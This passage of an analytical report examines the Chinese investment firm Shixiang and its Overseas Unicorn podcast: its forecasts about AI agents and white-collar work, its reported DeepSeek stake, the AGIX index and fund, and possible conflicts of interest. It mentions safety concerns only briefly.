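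So Shixiang was wrong to call its prediction a fact in progress, at least for white-collar workers as a whole. Its wording still fits the evidence better than a forecast of mass layoffs would have. If established workers keep their jobs while fewer beginners are hired, the present generation could be the last large one. But a 19 per cent gap is far from the disappearance of office work, and Canada's figures leave some doubt about how much of the decline is due to AI.

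### From counting users to pricing work

The April 2026 episode explains why Shixiang took the prediction so seriously. The team said laboratories were no longer competing mainly for chatbot users and now wanted the top 1 per cent of users, whose work is worth the most. OpenAI was pushing its coding tool Codex, and Anthropic was moving into finance, law and health. The team estimated that the white-collar wages at stake worldwide were $40 trillion a year, which looks high because it would be about a third of world output.

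Shixiang expressed the change as two formulas. An internet company's value used to depend on daily users multiplied by advertising revenue per user. An AI company's value would depend on tokens consumed (the small pieces of text that models process) multiplied by the price of a task. The second formula isn't quite right, because revenue is the number of tasks multiplied by the price of each, but the idea is clear. An app with 10 million daily users who each bring in five cents earns $500,000 a day. An agent company can earn the same by completing 100,000 tasks at $5 each, perhaps for only a few thousand customers.

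The team used the same reasoning to forecast that cheap models would account for 80 per cent of tokens and top models for 80 per cent of spending. If both forecasts are right, a token from a top model would cost on average 16 times as much as one from a cheap model. Yao's example of the engineer shows why a customer might pay that. The team added a less rational motive, the fear of missing out on the best agent when competitors have hired it.

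They were also confident that only model companies could build a production-grade harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, tracks its work and catches errors. Yao had been less sure in January, when he thought separate companies could do well with business customers by building on somebody else's model, because the two jobs need different skills. China's short-lived rush to OpenClaw suggests a harness is hard to get right, but it doesn't suggest that only model companies can build one.

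One chapter covered how errors compound when several agents work in sequence. If each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time and every step has to work, a ten-step task succeeds about 60 per cent of the time and a twenty-step task about 36 per cent. Yang had raised the same problem at AGI-Next. It is a serious objection to the idea that agents will soon take over whole jobs, since most jobs have far more than twenty steps. However, an agent that checks its own work can recover from some mistakes.

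Shixiang described the episode as the first of a revived series, but it is still the latest in the feed.

### Safety since 2025

The podcast has included very little on AI safety or governance in these two years. Neither appears in the titles of the nine episodes or in the titles listed as recommended reading with them. One 2025 list includes an interview with a researcher on Anthropic's Claude 4, but its title is about reinforcement learning and computing power. The lists cover only a small part of what Overseas Unicorn publishes on WeChat, so it may have written about safety elsewhere. Even so, the emphasis is quite different from early 2023.

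In April 2026, the team called the partly automated loop in AI research, in which a model writes code and runs experiments that help to build its successor, the most frightening development of all. This was the closest the team came to a warning. Safety researchers worry about the loop because each cycle may leave people less time to check what has changed. The chapter headings in 海外独角兽 turn next to harnesses, and none is about who should supervise the process.

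Lin had been more explicit at AGI-Next. When Li asked about the next paradigm, Lin imagined models that take cues from their surroundings and decide for themselves what to do. Lin thought this would create a problem of "behavioral safety", bigger than that of models saying something unacceptable. Lin worried that a model might do something terrible, such as throw a bomb into a conference hall, and compared the remedy to raising a child, who needs good values as well as abilities. In the Geopolitechs transcript, Li next asks where self-learning will make its first breakthrough. ChinaTalk's shorter translation omits the remark about safety.

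## What Shixiang invests in, and how that bears on its research

Shixiang is primarily an investment firm, and its money reportedly comes from Chinese internet companies and technology entrepreneurs. F4 Fund reported in September 2026 that the firm managed $1.5 billion and had a "long-only" fund of roughly $500 million, meaning one that buys shares but never bets on their price falling.

F4 Fund also credits Shixiang with putting more than $1 billion into more than 20 private technology companies, or about $50 million each. It names ByteDance, SpaceX, Epic Games (maker of *Fortnite*) and, since 2026, DeepSeek. The portfolio is supposedly worth over $600 billion in total, which must be the value of the whole companies, since Shixiang could own only a small fraction of that. F4 Fund attributes the totals to undated "public reporting" and does not say when Shixiang bought its first three named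 holdings or how much it owns. The profile is also inconsistent in places, listing a usual investment of $10 million to $250 million but later saying that the firm does not publish such figures. The totals are best read as a rough guide to the firm's size.

### Buying shares that already exist

According to F4 Fund, Shixiang buys both new and existing shares in private companies. A company creates and sells new shares in a funding round, so the money goes into the business. Existing shares are bought from someone who already owns them, such as an early employee or an older fund. If Shixiang bought 10,000 shares from an engineer at $90 each, the full $900,000 would go to the engineer and none to the company. Investors call this a secondary purchase, but "secondary market" in Shixiang's job titles means listed shares.

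Outsiders can often invest in a sought-after company only by buying existing shares, because the company may raise money rarely and can choose its investors. The company can often block the sale or buy the shares itself, so a buyer still needs its goodwill. Some investors instead buy part of a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold the shares.

The main drawback is poor information. In the prospectus for a fund that can buy private companies, KraneShares (2024), a New York fund manager, warns that the fund may have only limited access to those companies' actual financial results. The shares may also never be listed, or the fund may be unable to sell them at the price it has put on them.

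### The reported stake in DeepSeek

DeepSeek took no outside money until its first funding round, which began in April 2026 and raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). F4 Fund reports that Shixiang contributed 1.5 billion yuan, citing the Chinese portal Sina Finance, among others. The original Chinese report has not been found, and the claim is unconfirmed.

International coverage named larger investors, including Tencent, the battery maker CATL, JD.com, NetEase and IDG Capital. Guiji Guancha Pro (2026), a Chinese technology publication, reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in 20 billion yuan, Tencent 10 billion, CATL 5 billion, and NetEase, JD.com and IDG Capital 3 billion each. This totals 44 billion, which leaves at least 6 billion for a state AI fund and everyone else. Shixiang's 1.5 billion would fit within that remainder, but so would many other combinations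 of investors.

At about $220 million, the investment would be more than four times Shixiang's average and about 15 per cent of the money it reportedly manages, but it would buy only about 0.4 per cent of DeepSeek. Shixiang did have an advantage in this round as a Beijing firm. Semafor, citing Reuters, reported that geopolitical constraints confined DeepSeek's fundraising to China, which kept out the American funds that Shixiang would normally compete with.

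Shixiang could have invested in DeepSeek's round without being named, because some investors came in through other funds. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) draws on a disclosure by Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker whose subsidiary had invested indirectly through a private-equity fund. Korrun filed the disclosure as a listed company, but Shixiang is private and has no similar reason to announce what it owns. TMTPost's *Seven Questions About DeepSeek's Over 50 Billion Yuan Financing Round* (2026) noted that neither DeepSeek nor the investors had officially confirmed the round at the time.

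The terms were unusually strict. Most investors had to go through a limited partnership that Liang manages, received no votes and agreed not to sell for five years, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. Only the state AI fund invested directly and kept its voting rights. If Shixiang took part on the ordinary terms, it has no say in how DeepSeek is run and cannot sell before 2031, whatever its researchers learn in the meantime. In late July, DeepSeek told its backers of a funding pause after viral posts, according to Fan and Li's *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (2026).

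If the investment in DeepSeek is real, Overseas Unicorn was writing about the company well before it. Its September 2025 reading list includes an article with several judgements about DeepSeek, and a DeepSeek-Prover researcher was interviewed on the podcast that June.

### The AGIX index and its fund

Shixiang's best-documented financial product is a stock index, a list of shares with a rule for how much each one counts. Shixiang announced the AGIX index (ticker SOLEAGIX) in June 2024 and presented it as a Nasdaq 100 for the AI age. It said it had screened more than a thousand listed companies and kept about 50 with high "AI purity". They fall into three groups: hardware (such as chips and data centres), infrastructure (such as cloud services and security) and applications.

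A KraneShares fund with the ticker AGIX began trading on Nasdaq on 18 July 2024. It buys shares to track what was then called the Solactive Etna Artificial General Intelligence Index, named after Solactive, the German company that calculates it, and Etna Capital Management, a Hong Kong investment firm. The index had 41 members just before the fund launched and 55 in March 2026.

Etna gave each company an AI Exposure Score from zero to five, based on its public filings, press releases and business descriptions. The index then sets weights by a simple rule:

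weight ∝ AI Exposure Score × market value of the freely traded shares

For example, a company worth $500 billion with a score of five counts for 25 per cent more than a company worth $1 trillion with a score of two. Each company is capped at 10 per cent of the index and each group at 40 per cent. Research affects the index through the score, which relies heavily on judgement. Two of the score's four criteria are how far AI is changing a company's business and how well its AI products are progressing.

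Unlike the index, the fund can also own private companies, which Etna originally chose. Anthropic made up 4.34 per cent of the fund on 4 March 2025, according to ETFdb (2025), a website about exchange-traded funds, and the fund added Elon Musk's xAI a few months later. US rules limit such hard-to-sell assets to 15 per cent of a fund like this one. To value the private companies, KraneShares starts with the price in the latest funding round and adjusts it using other sales of the company's shares.

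KraneShares' *AI ETF Overview* (2026) reports that the index returned 82 per cent from the fund's launch to the end of September 2026, against 56 per cent for the Nasdaq 100. The fund returned 93 per cent, and KraneShares credits the fund's private holdings for the difference from the index. KraneShares sells the fund, and the comparison covers just over two years in which investors were very keen on AI. Still, it suggests that the scores picked out companies that gained from the boom, as Shixiang designed the index to do.

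### Etna, Worldline and Li

Shixiang says it designed the AGIX index, while KraneShares and Solactive attach Etna's name to it. The shared ticker shows they mean the same index. Solactive (2024) said at the launch that the scores came from "KraneShares and its partners", without mentioning Shixiang.

Li appears to be the link between Shixiang and Etna. FINTRX's *Etna Capital*, an entry in a commercial database of investment advisers, lists Guangmi Li as Etna's chief executive. This is very probably the same Li, since Etna is the firm behind his index. FINTRX describes Etna's owners only as a foreign entity and an individual. These could be Shixiang and Li, but the description would fit many other firms, so it doesn't establish common ownership.

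Li's daily role at Etna is also unclear. The SFC Network's *Etna Capital Management Company Limited*, which summarises Hong Kong's public register, shows that Etna has had licences to advise on securities and manage assets since November 2022. Li is not among the nine people it lists as having held a licence there. The two databases give the same office and share two names, so they describe the same firm. Perhaps Li leads Etna while others do the regulated work. KraneShares' prospectus named two others, Solomon Bier and Max Chen, as Etna's portfolio managers for the fund.

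KraneShares (2026) announced that from 14 August 2026 Etna would no longer be the fund's sub-adviser, an outside firm that helps manage it, and removed Chen from the fund's documents. The index became the Solactive Worldline Artificial General Intelligence Index but kept its ticker. By the end of September, KraneShares named Worldline Capital as sub-adviser.

In its notice, KraneShares gave no reason for the change. Its managers and other investors had bought control of the company from a Chinese investment bank in June. That purchase meant KraneShares had to renew its contracts with sub-advisers, so this may simply have been a convenient time to switch.

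Worldline could also be a new name for Etna or a firm that some of Etna's staff started. KraneShares describes the two in similar terms. Its *AGIX FAQ* describes Etna as "founded by AI‑native engineers and investors", and the September presentation describes Worldline as built by "AI-native investors, engineers, and operators". But this could just be how KraneShares likes to advertise a sub-adviser, and a change of name alone would not explain why Chen left the fund. Nothing public connects Worldline with Li or Shixiang. The switch from Etna to Worldline explains why newer pages about the fund no longer mention Etna, but not whether Shixiang still has anything to do with the index.

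### How the investments could affect the research

Overseas Unicorn publishes opinions about companies that Shixiang, its clients or the AGIX fund may own. Perplexity is the clearest example. In June 2024, Li and Zhang Xiaojun singled it out as a success and discussed what protected it from Google and OpenAI, and whether it would stay independent. ETFdb later described Etna as an early investor in Perplexity, Anthropic and xAI. It is unclear when Etna bought its Perplexity shares, or whether Li was already Etna's chief executive at the time of the conversation. If Etna already owned the shares and Li already ran it, he was praising a company in which his other firm had a stake.

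None of the podcast's notes, including those for that episode, disclose holdings. The WeChat articles may include disclosures, and a speaker may have mentioned a stake in a recording, but someone who reads only the notes would not know there were any holdings to disclose.

There is a good case that owning shares improves research. Investors have more to lose than commentators when they are wrong about a company, since they lose money and perhaps clients. Shareholders may also receive information that outsiders do not, and founders have more reason to talk to them. The DeepSeek terms would strengthen this argument in one respect, because a shareholder who can't sell for five years gains nothing from enthusiasm that fades in six months and has to think about how the company will do in the long run.

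But bad publicity could hurt the same shareholder at any time over five years, and it cannot sell its shares if its researchers change their minds. A long-only fund has a similar bias, since it cannot profit from finding out that a company is overrated. A harsh article could also damage the goodwill Shixiang needs to buy a company's shares. These incentives most likely affect what the publication leaves out, since an analyst who concludes that a company is weak can write about a different one without publishing anything false.

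The choice of subjects follows the firm's investment interests. F4 Fund lists Shixiang's investment themes as AGI laboratories, robotics, AI for science and software for agents. Apart from robotics, these are also the main subjects of the podcast's 2025 interviews. This could be bias, or it could be that the firm studies a field and then invests in it, which is what it means by "research first".

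Fees create a different incentive, because a fund manager earns more as the fund grows, whichever companies do well. KraneShares charges 0.99 per cent of the fund's assets a year, and Etna was entitled to 30 per cent of that fee. Etna received nothing in the year to March 2025 and $227,000 the following year, which is small beside the $1.5 billion that Shixiang reportedly manages. The fund has since grown to $1.13 billion. At Etna's old rate, a sub-adviser would now earn about $3.4 million a year, enough to give it a real interest in keeping the public excited about AI.

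Li's recorded opinions don't consistently promote what he owned. His April 2024 forecast favoured open models, which was bad for anyone with money in Anthropic, a seller of closed ones. By April 2026 his colleagues expected most spending to go to the best models. That would greatly benefit Anthropic's shareholders, including the AGIX fund, which Etna still sub-advised. The evidence had also moved in that direction, so the investments may not have caused the change of view, but the team should have mentioned the connection.
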